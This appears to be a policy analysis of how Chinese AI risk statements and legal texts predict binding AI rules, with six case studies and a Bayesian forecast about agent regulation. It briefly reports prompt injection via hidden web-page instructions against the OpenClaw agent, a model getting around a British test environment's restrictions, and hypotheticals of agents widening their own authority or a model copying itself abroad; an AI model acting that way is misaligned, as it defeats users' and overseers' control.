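By early December nobody had published an official draft or a date for a first reading. If the State Council submitted a bill in February 2027 and it took the usual six to fourteen months to pass, it would become law between August 2027 and April 2028. Companies would normally get some time to prepare before it took effect. A comprehensive AI law is therefore unlikely to be in force before late 2027, though one now looks considerably more likely to pass eventually than it did in 2025.

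### Extreme risk in the scholars' drafts

Academics have written several model AI laws, but officials have not published any. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) began its drafts in 2023 as part of a government-funded research project. According to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*, such drafts are typically an early step towards legislation, but legislators differ in how much they use them.

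| Draft | Approach | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| CASS model law, from August 2023 | Comprehensive; a dedicated AI regulator; licences for listed high-risk activities | Outline of version 4.0 covers catastrophic crises and loss of control |
| Draft led by the China University of Political Science and Law, 2024 | Comprehensive; strong on liability and intellectual property | A 2026 article from the university calls for frontier safety standards and accountability |
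| Nanjing University basic law, April 2026 | Thirteen pages of principles | Bans some harmful uses; counts some systemic risks as high-risk |
| Zhejiang University draft, autumn 2026 | Version 2.0 adds detailed rules on agents | Limits agents to the authority a user gives them |

The CASS model law contains the strongest tool. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a system of licences and registration based on a "negative list". A company would need a licence for anything on the list, while other AI products would face lighter requirements. If the government put the most capable models on the list, it could block their release directly by refusing a licence.

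The drafters paid more attention to extreme risk over time. A 2025 update added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. In early 2026 the drafters outlined ten changes for version 4.0. One would require developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, to monitor and assess the risk that technical loss of control or chains of failures could lead to "systemic and catastrophic crises". Another would extend these duties to AI agents.

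The China University of Political Science and Law has moved in the same direction. Its 2024 draft, which CSET translated, focuses more on who pays when an AI tool causes harm, and would let companies use copyrighted works for training in most cases. But in 2026 the university published an article that said AI risks were shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" and called for emergency procedures and oversight throughout a model's life. AI Safety in China concluded that if China passes a national AI law, it is now more likely to cover extreme risks.

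The two newest groups weaken that conclusion a little. Article 25 of the Nanjing draft bans uses that harm national security, support terrorism, manipulate children or allow unlawful mass surveillance. Article 26 treats a system as high-risk if, for example, it can make decisions automatically or spread material on a large scale and might trigger systemic risk. This wording could cover a frontier model, but also a popular video app. The lead author, Chen Kun, wants a separate law on risk regulation, so he may have left the details for that law.

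Zhejiang University released version 2.0 of its draft on 7 November 2026. According to a Cover News report translated by Cowhig (2026), the draft says the user must be able to set the agent's task, its powers and how long they last, and can suspend or withdraw permission. The agent may not widen its own authority by reinterpreting the task or calling other tools. Li Wenlong, who co-wrote the draft, explained that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants could not then place an order.

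The wrong meal is a trivial harm, but the rule is also relevant to a more serious risk, that an agent gives itself new powers, which people worried about loss of control want to prevent. The Zhejiang paper derives a similar duty from the ordinary law of agency, which already covers people who exceed their instructions. Legislators may accept this more easily than a chapter on catastrophe, because courts know how to apply it and consumers would benefit immediately.

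Zhi gives another reason to expect a cautious law. He told Legal Daily that legislation over the next three to five years should concentrate on data, legal liability and international governance, and should give the existing registration and safety assessment systems higher legal status. He said a comprehensive law should wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how people use it and how current rules are working. He is one scholar, but his priorities are very close to the State Council's list.

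I think the eventual law has a good chance of including a general duty to monitor risks and prepare for emergencies. This duty would match Xi's language and Article 20, and it would cost companies relatively little. A licence for frontier models is much less likely, because it would conflict with the emphasis on development in every official plan since 2025.

### What legal analysis offers a forecaster

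Legal analysis is most useful for ruling things out. For example, a ministry cannot create large fines on its own, so a forecaster can rule out a CAC measure with a 50 million yuan penalty unless a law already provides for one.

It also directs attention to dull but important texts, such as the revision of the rules on internet information services included in the State Council's 2026 plan. The CAC cites those rules as a basis for its algorithm and deepfake provisions, so a revision could expand the agency's power over AI companies. The revision might come before the AI law and get much less press coverage.

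Drafting stages provide the best evidence on timing. The CAC published its draft rule on generative AI in April 2023, issued the final text in July and put it into force in August. The companion rule took about seven months to go from draft to effect. GB/T 45654 took effect about a year and a half after its public draft of May 2024. Once a draft is out for consultation, a forecaster can usually name the subject of the final rule with confidence and estimate its start date to within a few months.

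The contents are less certain. The CAC softened the generative AI rule before it was final, dropping the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The draft also made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, but the final rule only requires them to take effective steps to improve it. When a CAC draft contains a costly duty for the whole industry, I expect the final rule to contain a softer version.

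Local rules can give earlier warning of national ones. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for more forward-looking national safety rules. Zhi expects local experiments and court cases to supply material for a national law. If several cities adopt the same duty for AI agents and companies manage to comply, national drafters will have a tested text to copy.

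### Where legal analysis fails

Legal texts contain little about risks that officials have not yet noticed. Readers of the 2025 legislative plans could not have predicted that a popular AI agent would prompt warnings from several Chinese agencies early in 2026, or how quickly those agencies would move on to standards and guidance.

Binding rules and legislative plans are no better at predicting politics. The AI law's disappearance from the 2025 plan surprised people who had read the previous two plans carefully. Personnel changes can also matter, and statutes don't show what a new minister will want. The Standing Committee removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology on the day it ratified the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement. His ministry issued the ethics measures with nine other institutions and has a large role in technical standards.

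Selective enforcement may be the most serious problem. Angela Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, argued that China's regulators were being lenient towards AI companies and that delayed regulation could lead to accidents or even disasters. The text of the Interim Measures made China look strict, but for almost two years there were so few published penalties that the Measures seemed barely to exist. Neither the text nor the penalties showed the constant testing that entrepreneurs had described to Sheehan.

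One contribution to DigiChina's 2023 forum on the first CASS draft noted that China already had strong tools in its algorithm register and security reviews, and that a negative list could strengthen them. But it predicted that officials would adjust both the rules and how they carried them out as their concerns changed, however complete the legal framework was. It therefore called understanding how Chinese people perceive AI risks a "critical complement" to legal analysis. That seems especially true for enforcement, because officials can use the same text to justify a quiet phone call or a national campaign.

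## Did stated risks become rules? Six cases

Only some of the Chinese warnings about AI since 2024 have been followed by rules. Six cases give a rough idea of how often this happened: labels on AI-generated content, emotional dependence on chatbots, agents, AI emergencies, weapons misuse and loss of control, and open-weight models.

A case counts as a "binding rule" only if a text that imposes legal duties addresses the stated risk. Guidance and voluntary standards count as "soft guidance". The delay is the time between a statement that a forecaster could have used when it was made and the publication of the final text. Choosing that statement takes some judgement, because several of these risks were already well known in China when the Framework listed them.

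### Labels on AI-generated content

China's first labelling duty came in November 2019, almost five years before the first Framework, when the CAC and two other agencies told online audio and video services to label unreal content made with techniques such as deep learning. Earlier that year, legislators working on the civil code had discussed faked likenesses in April, and a face-swapping app called Zao had caused an uproar over privacy at the end of the summer. The deepfake rule of 2023 extended the labelling duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced that rule to the Party's long-standing worry about who creates and spreads online content. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at the big platforms then helped to shape it.

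TC260 addressed labelling late. In version 1.0 of its framework, published on 9 September 2024, it warned that users would struggle to recognise AI output without clear labels. Five days later, the CAC published draft labelling measures and a draft national standard to go with them. The CAC and three other agencies issued the final measures in March 2025. The measures and the mandatory standard both took effect on 1 September 2025.

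The measures require two kinds of label, as did the draft put out for consultation. One is visible or audible, and the other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the service that made the content. Suppose a shop uses an AI tool to make a video of a handbag and posts it on a video platform. The tool has to add the hidden label and, if the video could mislead viewers, a visible one. The platform has to check for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that AI made the video. If someone has stripped the metadata but the platform finds other traces of AI, it has to mark the video as suspected AI content.

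The binding rule came six months after the Framework's warning, but the CAC must have started work well before TC260 published its list, because four agencies don't write a rule and a technical standard in five days. A forecaster would have done at least as well by reading the deepfake rule and asking what it would take to enforce it, since the 2025 measures mostly add technical detail to an existing requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) had recommended something similar. It broke China's first three AI rules into their terms, concepts and requirements, and traced each part to its origin, so that readers could project where the rules would go next.

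### Emotional dependence on AI companions

TC260 warned in September 2025 that people would come to depend emotionally on humanlike AI. The CAC published a draft rule on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services" about three months later. On 10 April 2026 it issued the final version with four other agencies, and the rule took effect on 15 July. This case best supports using the Framework to forecast rules, because the warning came early enough before the draft to be useful and the final binding rule was issued only seven months after the warning.

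As AI Safety in China had expected, the final rule is easier on companies than the draft in several ways. The draft covered all humanlike AI, but the final text covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The CAC also renamed a chapter on "service regulation" to put "promotion" first, and added childcare and support for people with special needs to the uses it encourages.

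The most expensive requirement in the draft was that a human take over the conversation if a user told a chatbot that they were thinking of suicide. A company with millions of users would have needed trained staff on duty all night. The final rule instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures", including offering help, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and software can do most of this.

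Protections for children, by contrast, became stricter. The draft had a single "minor mode", but the final rule requires several modes for different age groups, and parental consent for users under 14. It forbids content for minors that might lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, feel extreme emotions or develop bad habits. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other virtual intimate relationships, though they may still offer them to adults.

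The CAC had made a similar choice in 2023. Its draft rule on generative AI required providers to prevent users from relying too much on generated content, and the final version limited this duty to minors. A forecaster who knew that history could have guessed in December 2025 that the duties towards adults would shrink and those towards children would not. The Framework offered no basis for that guess, since it described dependence as a problem for people in general. Existing law may also have helped preserve the duties towards minors, because a State Council regulation on protecting children online gave the CAC a firm legal basis for them. Strict duties for children also cost most companies less than staffing a crisis line.

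### Agents

Officials moved fastest on agents, and they moved before the Framework did. The cause was OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Chinese users call "Lobster". AI Safety in China traced how the response developed in early 2026:

- On 5 February, the industry ministry's database of software flaws warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw.
- In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. It also warned about malicious plug-ins and about the agent misreading what its user wants.
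- A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation.
- By early April, TC260 had drafted a practice guide that takes users from installing OpenClaw to removing it, and had made agents one of its six priorities for the year.

Later that month TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in general. It sorted 11 threats by what an agent does: perceive, plan, remember and act. The committee concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also addressed human control, recommending limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 proposed eight new standards and wanted six within a year or two, probably starting with a basic security framework.

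The CAC and other agencies issued their guidelines on agents in May, three months after the first warning. The Framework's section on agents came out four months after the guidelines, too late to help predict them.

Policy work on agents was under way before the OpenClaw craze. Standards writers were working on a national standard for agent security and an industry standard for the protocol that connects agents to outside tools. The AI Industry Alliance had collected its companies' promises on agents in early February. The craze seems to have turned this slow technical work into an urgent public matter. The security ministry's manual drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and readers forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat.

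The main change was in the audience. The first warnings told individual users how to protect themselves. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and the Alliance began testing the cloud platforms where people run OpenClaw. A few cloud companies are presumably much easier to influence than many hobbyists.

In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao treats the rules on agents, AI companions and research ethics as signs of a shift from broad principles to detailed, operational requirements. That describes their contents fairly, but the agent guidelines lack the legal force of the other two. Agents that offer text or images to the public must also follow the generative AI rule, but that rule deals with what they produce and barely covers what they do. The agent case is therefore scored as soft guidance.

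### Emergency response

TC260 began work on its emergency guidelines for generative AI services before Xi called for AI emergency response at the Politburo session in April 2025. It released a draft in December 2024, two months before AI appeared in the national emergency plan and four months before the session. It published the final guidelines in September 2025, five months after the session.

Of the leaders' main statements, only the plenum decision of July 2024 came before the draft. It called for AI oversight but did not mention an emergency guide. TC260 may have read the decision as a request for one, since the clause on AI appeared among measures on public safety. Or TC260 may have started the guide for its own reasons, and the leaders later endorsed work already under way. The dates fit both explanations. Counted from the plenum, the delay is 14 months.

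The guidelines are also narrower than the leaders' language. According to AI Safety in China, they set out procedures and institutional arrangements but mention frontier risks only briefly. That is understandable for a text about ordinary AI services. The operator of a chatbot that starts leaking customer records can switch off the feature, preserve the logs, tell the authorities and repair the fault. But an operator could not switch off a model that had copied itself to servers in another country, and would need help from other companies and governments.

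TC260's guidelines are not binding, but other rules give AI companies some binding emergency duties. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prepare plans for cybersecurity incidents, and CAC measures that took effect in November 2025 require most operators to report serious incidents within four hours. These duties apply to an AI company when hackers break into its systems, just as they do to a bank. It is less clear whether a model giving a user dangerous instructions counts as an incident if there is no break-in or damage to a network. The case scores as soft guidance because the binding duties were not a response to warnings about AI.

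### Weapons misuse and loss of control

TC260 has named both of these risks since the first Framework in September 2024, and its February 2024 guidance had already mentioned deception and self-improvement. For a while, a standard seemed to be the next step. In January 2025 the committee published a plan for standards to implement the Framework, and AI Safety in China noted that technical standards plans from that period included frontier risks. But the first national standards on AI security, finalized a few months later, still focused on current harms, according to AI Safety in China.

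The statements have become stronger since then. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, an AI Safety in China headline said that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The binding texts have hardly changed. As of early December 2026, there still seems to be no Chinese rule that requires a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a weapon or will shut down when ordered to.

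Some existing rules come close. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law sets no detailed duties for companies, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also notes. Criminal law punishes people who make or trade in dangerous pathogens and poisons, with or without AI, but it gives developers no instructions about testing.

The April 2026 measures on ethics review are more relevant because they bind laboratories before a product exists. They grew out of a separate policy on research ethics, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces to a 2022 top-level document and 2023 trial measures. The 2023 measures already required outside experts to re-examine plans for highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health was at stake. So a Chinese laboratory that wants to build an AI agent to run a chemical plant needs a committee's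 approval first, but the committee could approve the project without anyone testing whether the agent resists interruption.

The last candidate is China's new control on AI exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict the export of 23 AI technologies. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that one purpose was to keep AI always under human control, and warned that "non-state actors" might obtain the technology. Xi's phrase had finally been used to explain a measure that companies must obey, since exporters have had to register from the day of the announcement. But the spokesperson's example was software that writes and mutates malicious code. The draft also covers some technology for handling pathogens, but lists it under biomedicine, with no link to AI. Neither item requires AI developers to test for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

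China has agreed with the United States to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These commitments concern governments and do not change developers' duties.

Weapons misuse and loss of control score "nothing" 27 months after the first Framework. That could still change, since labelling took more than five years to get from its first short clause to a detailed rule with a mandatory standard. But labelling started with a binding clause, and these two risks do not yet have one.

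### Open-weight models

In September 2025 TC260 warned that open-weight models can spread flaws and help criminals, but the government kept supporting them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why in detail. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, but releasing their models openly lets programmers around the world improve them for free. Chipmakers in China can adapt their products to a model whose weights they hold. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run it offline on secret data, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

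Companies have their own motives for releasing open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a start-up short of chips has trouble serving many users while training its next model, so it may gain more from the attention an open release brings. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that most people cannot afford to run them at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which can afford to, already has better models. The point about cost gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

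Legal scholars have proposed a compromise called tiered governance. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should only have to file a notice for basic open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would keep technology vital to national security closed, or nearly so. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that could help work out how to synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon. In July the commerce ministry discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Later that month, a commentary account run by state television explained the tiered approach to the public.

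The October draft took up part of this idea. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) went through its annex and found that a large model would count as restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The export controls would also cover advanced agent systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. An outright export ban would cover models trained on what China calls its core data. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

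For a restricted model, the consequences would depend on how the company offers it abroad:

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment in the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, an online service or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
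| From a new open-source release | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| On another organisation's servers abroad | Controlled; needs a licence |

The exemption for public technology makes practical sense, because regulators cannot use a licence to recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But the risks TC260 described come from these publicly available files. The draft also covers only transfers out of China, so it would not apply to a fraud gang in Guangdong that retrains a Chinese model.

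The temporary registration duty is real but light. The commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) mainly requires details of the technology's exporter, recipient, destination, use and price. Those details suit a sale to a foreign company much better than a file that anyone can download, and none concerns safety tests. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered models it had not yet released.

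A company then did more about the dangers of open weights than the draft would require. On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about three trillion parameters. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The draft had come out eight days earlier, which is too little time to retrain a model of that size, so Moonshot probably had other reasons. One may have been the incident in August, when its previous model got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

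The motives behind the draft also differ from TC260's. Cui Fan, a trade scholar, told Global Times that an updated list could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's advanced technology. His concern is losing a commercial and strategic lead, which would be a concern even if open models were safe. The item on malicious code does address misuse, but it applies to specialised attack technology whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

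Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. The case scores "nothing" because no rule yet addresses the two risks TC260 named. A more generous scorer could count the registration duty as a binding rule that came after 13 months.

### The scores

| Case | Statement that starts the clock | Draft | Final text | Score | Delay |
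|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | September 2024 | CAC measures and mandatory standard, early 2025 | Binding rule | 6 months |
| Emotional dependence | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | December 2025 | CAC measures, April 2026 | Binding rule | 7 months |
| Agents | Warning about OpenClaw, February 2026 | TC260 practice guide, by early April 2026 | Joint guidelines, May 2026 | Soft guidance | 3 months |
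| Emergency response | Third Plenum, July 2024 | December 2024 | TC260 guidelines, September 2025 | Soft guidance | 14 months |
| Weapons misuse and loss of control | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | None | None | Nothing | 27 months so far |
| Open-weight models | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Export list, October 2026, on other risks | None; temporary registration duty only | Nothing | Nearly 15 months so far |

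Both binding rules came from the CAC and deal with what an AI product shows or says to the public. The agency had regulated such content for years and had older rules to build on. Regulating the risks in the two cases that score "nothing" would require someone to judge a model's abilities before release, which no Chinese regulator does routinely for frontier risks.

The delays are less informative than they look because they depend on the starting dates chosen. Choosing favourable dates could produce an impressive average. Measured from 2019, when labelling first came up, the first binding duty took about seven months and the detailed measures took almost six years. Measured from Xi's speech, the delay for emergency response falls from 14 months to five, although the draft was already public when he spoke.

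### Flaws in the test

Six cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the risks that Chinese officials name become binding rules. Two of the six did, but even if the six were a random sample of those risks, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

The six cases are also not a random sample. They are well known because something happened, or because foreigners care about them. A fair test would start from every risk in the Framework. TC260 also warned about pressure on energy supplies, falling demand for labour and the erosion of people's ability to learn. None of those warnings seems to have produced an AI rule with duties for developers, so including them would lower the success rate.

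The Framework's list of risks is also so long that almost any AI rule the CAC writes will cover a subject on it. Version 2.0 names nearly thirty risks, from biased data to the end of human control. A well-read student's list would also match almost every rule, so a match is weak evidence that the Framework predicts rules.

Starting from the list and counting how many of its risks led to rules is more demanding. Even an accurate count would give a forecaster only the average chance that a listed risk leads to a rule, without showing which risks are likely to do so.

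The most serious flaw is probably that the CAC both guides the committee that writes the Framework and writes many of the rules itself. When it is preparing a rule, the subject can easily end up on the Framework's list. The Framework and the rule would then both follow from a decision the CAC had already made, so a match between them would not show whether experts' warnings influence regulators. This almost certainly happened with labelling. It may also have happened with emotional dependence, since three months is a short time to conceive, write and clear a draft rule.

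A warning that only announces a decision already made can still help a forecaster if it comes early enough. The Framework mentioned labels five days before the draft rule on them, and emotional dependence about three months before the draft rule on that. It gave agents their own section four months after the guidelines on agents. Only the warning about emotional dependence would have given a company much time to prepare.

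## Forecasting rules from risk statements and law together

Analysts disagree about why Chinese officials write AI rules when they do. Some think expert debate shapes the rules. Others think the government now takes little notice of that debate, or that officials put growth first until something goes badly wrong. A forecaster has to take a position on this, because it determines how much a new entry in a list of risks should change the forecast.

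### Three accounts of what drives the rules

The most detailed account comes from the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- **Real-world roots.** A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem. Economic conditions limit what regulators can afford to do about it.
- **Xi Jinping and Party ideology.** Xi's priorities and the Party's worldview define what counts as a problem and rule out some answers.
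- **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about solutions.
- **The Party and state bureaucracies.** Ministries compete over the text. The CAC has usually written the draft alone, then brought in other agencies to sign the final version.

Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules himself, and thought most of the work happened in the last two layers.

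The protections for delivery couriers are probably the best example. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) found that the Party turned against recommendation algorithms because the news app Toutiao was choosing what people read. In 2020 a magazine article drawing on sociologists' research described how delivery software exploited and endangered couriers. It caused an outcry, and within a year officials had added protections for couriers to a rule that had started as content control. Companies had influence too. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis", which regulators used in place of "deepfakes".

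A forecaster who accepts this account should follow expert debate closely and give more weight to the Framework, which Sheehan and Singer think could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does.

Sheehan starts from finished rules and works backwards, so he mostly finds proposals that succeeded and can't tell how many similar ones were never adopted. He also forecast in 2023 that a draft AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024, but no official draft had appeared by December 2026.

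The newsletter Geopolitechs was more sceptical in September 2025. It said that academics still debated AI governance intensely, but that the government had become much more cautious and many of these debates seemed to have little influence on policy. It also said that the CAC was in no rush to issue binding rules and kept its influence through TC260 and the yearly Framework. Scholars have now written several draft AI laws and there is still no official one, which supports the claim about their limited influence. The claim about binding rules has held up less well, because the CAC published its draft rules on AI companions three months later.

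The legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Chinese state puts economic growth first. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little commitment to strict regulation. American chip controls weaken that commitment further by intensifying the rivalry between the two countries. Job losses, discrimination and misinformation had not yet threatened political stability when she wrote. Officials therefore control content strictly but otherwise use law largely to signal support for the industry. In November 2023, for example, the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an AI-generated image, and the judge said this would encourage people to use AI.

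Zhang expects problems to build up under this leniency. In a summary for a University of Cologne blog, she warns that by the time top policymakers see the full harm, it could be too late to reverse it. On her account, China would crack down on AI only after a shock. She cites Covid-19 and the 2021 energy crisis as cases where it responded late and then forcefully.

The repeated softening of CAC drafts fits her account well. The companion rule fits less well because no obvious disaster preceded it, although its strictest duties protect children and cost most companies little. Her account is also hard to test unless forecasters say beforehand what would count as a shock. Otherwise, they can call almost any earlier accident the cause of a rule.

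*China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), a later Carnegie Endowment paper, puts more weight on how confident China's leaders feel. It says they tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy can bear it, and loosen control when they feel behind. This explains the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 and the looser period after ChatGPT. But in 2025 DeepSeek's success raised leaders' confidence, which favors tighter control, while the economy stayed weak, which favors looser control. The paper says this makes Beijing harder to predict.

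The three main accounts lead to different forecasts:

| Account | What to watch most closely | Agents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Expert proposals and the Framework | Standards, then perhaps a measure that borrows from them | Standards and tests as the methods improve |
| Geopolitechs | The actions of the CAC and TC260 | More guidance and standards; a binding rule only when the CAC wants one | More text in the Framework, few duties |
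| Angela Zhang | The economy and accidents | Light rules until an agent causes serious harm | Little until a shock, then possibly abrupt limits |

Suppose scholars propose that an AI agent must ask its user before every payment, and companies object. If the CAC adopts the rule without an accident prompting it, that would support Sheehan's view. If it ignores the proposal for years and then suspends several agents after a wave of thefts, that would support Zhang's.

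Judging by the record so far, Sheehan's account is the most useful for guessing what a rule will contain, and Zhang's for guessing how much of the burden will remain in the final text. Geopolitechs' scepticism is a good reason not to raise a forecast much when another group of professors publishes a draft.

### Six questions to ask about a risk

A forecaster can combine risk statements with legal analysis by asking the same questions about every risk.

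1. **Is it newly added?** A new entry may mean that the CAC is preparing something. An entry that has been on the list for three editions without a rule probably faces some obstacle. It is also important to check that regulators had not already acted, as they had on agents.
2. **Does a ministry own it?** The signatures on earlier guidance are a good clue. The Carnegie Endowment notes that their order partly reflects influence. The state planning commission signed the generative AI rule second, ahead of five other bodies, which suggested that development interests had gained ground.
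3. **Is it on a work plan or legislative plan?** The wording matters, because "research" commits officials to much less than "submit for review".
4. **Does legal authority exist?** If not, a ministry can't act alone, and the forecast should allow time for the State Council or the legislature.
5. **What would compliance cost the industry?** High costs make delay or a softer final text more likely.
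6. **Has an incident occurred?** It matters where it happened, who suffered and whether officials can blame a foreigner.

Expert views help most with the first and last questions. Framework editions and institute reports show which risks are new, what could go wrong and whether anyone has a test for it. After an incident, experts supply the explanation that officials are likely to use. Legal analysis answers the question about authority and most of the question about ownership. It also shows which penalties are possible and how soon a rule could take effect. Plans have the form of legal documents but mostly reveal political intentions.

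Risk statements and law reveal little about what a rule will cost companies, so the forecaster has to look at what companies do. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen moved to disable their customised humanlike agents in July 2026, just before the companion rule took effect. This could mean that the rule was a heavy burden, but the companies may instead have been unwilling to spend much on a feature that earned little. Doubao told its users that the reason was a "product adjustment", and *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer who said that such products also had limited commercial prospects.

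The same episode shows that keywords can mislead forecasters. The "agents" that the two companies closed were personalised chat partners, at least for the users who complained of losing a long-term companion. It would be a mistake to count the episode as a rule on agents that book flights or write code.

### A worked forecast: a binding rule on agents by the end of 2027

The event to forecast is a Chinese authority publishing, by 31 December 2027, the final text of a binding rule mainly about AI agents. A general AI law with one article on agents would not count.

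Several recent texts would not count either. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national standard for connecting agents, which aims to cut costs and improve security so that more companies use agents. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on AI liability. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that providers of generative AI software are liable only if they are at fault, but that under the official commentary, developers and providers have a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. Courts could therefore make agent developers more careful without any new rule.

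The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule then says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a signal if the rule is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rule is not. A signal that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the forecast. All the numbers below are illustrative.

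The CAC has issued five binding AI rules since the end of 2021, or about one a year, on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, labels and companions. If five subjects are equally plausible candidates for the next rule, each has roughly a 20% chance over the next 13 months, so the prior odds are 0.25.

| Signal | Chance of seeing it if a rule is coming | Chance if not | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the rows above |
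|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CAC and other agencies issue guidelines on agents | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| TC260 makes agents a priority and gives them a Framework section | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| A popular agent prompts official security warnings | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Industry groups issue their own pacts on agents | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No draft rule by early December 2026 | 70% | nearly 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

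The pacts get a ratio slightly below 1 because self-regulation may replace a rule, but not far below 1 because pacts can also prepare companies for a later rule. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported one in July. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reported that 20 organisations led by CAICT launched another in November, with members including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. About half of the November pact's eight measures involve spreading agents or connecting them.

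The table has no row for legal authority because existing laws could support duties on most subjects the CAC might choose, including data and network security.

If the signals were independent, the forecaster could multiply the ratios in the fourth column:

0.25 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.84

Odds of 0.84 are a probability of about 46%.

But the first three signals are not independent. The "Lobster" craze prompted much of the official activity, and the CAC guides TC260. Once the forecaster knows that the CAC has issued guidelines, it is no surprise that TC260 treats agents as a priority. That might be 90% likely if a rule is coming and 80% likely if not, a ratio of only 1.1. The security warnings add nothing further, because the guidelines already reflect them. The calculation becomes:

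0.25 × 2 × 1.1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.31

The probability is now about 24%, roughly half the first estimate. The new estimate is better because officials who share a boss and react to the same event do not provide separate evidence.

The error gets much worse with more documents. Ten texts about agents, each with a ratio of 2, would appear to raise the chance from 20% to over 99%. Press reports make this error easy to make. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) said in September that the government was turning its principles into concrete rules for agents, but it named no rule and may well have been referring to the May guidelines.

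The prior matters too. If only three subjects were plausible candidates, the prior would be about one in three and the final answer 38%.

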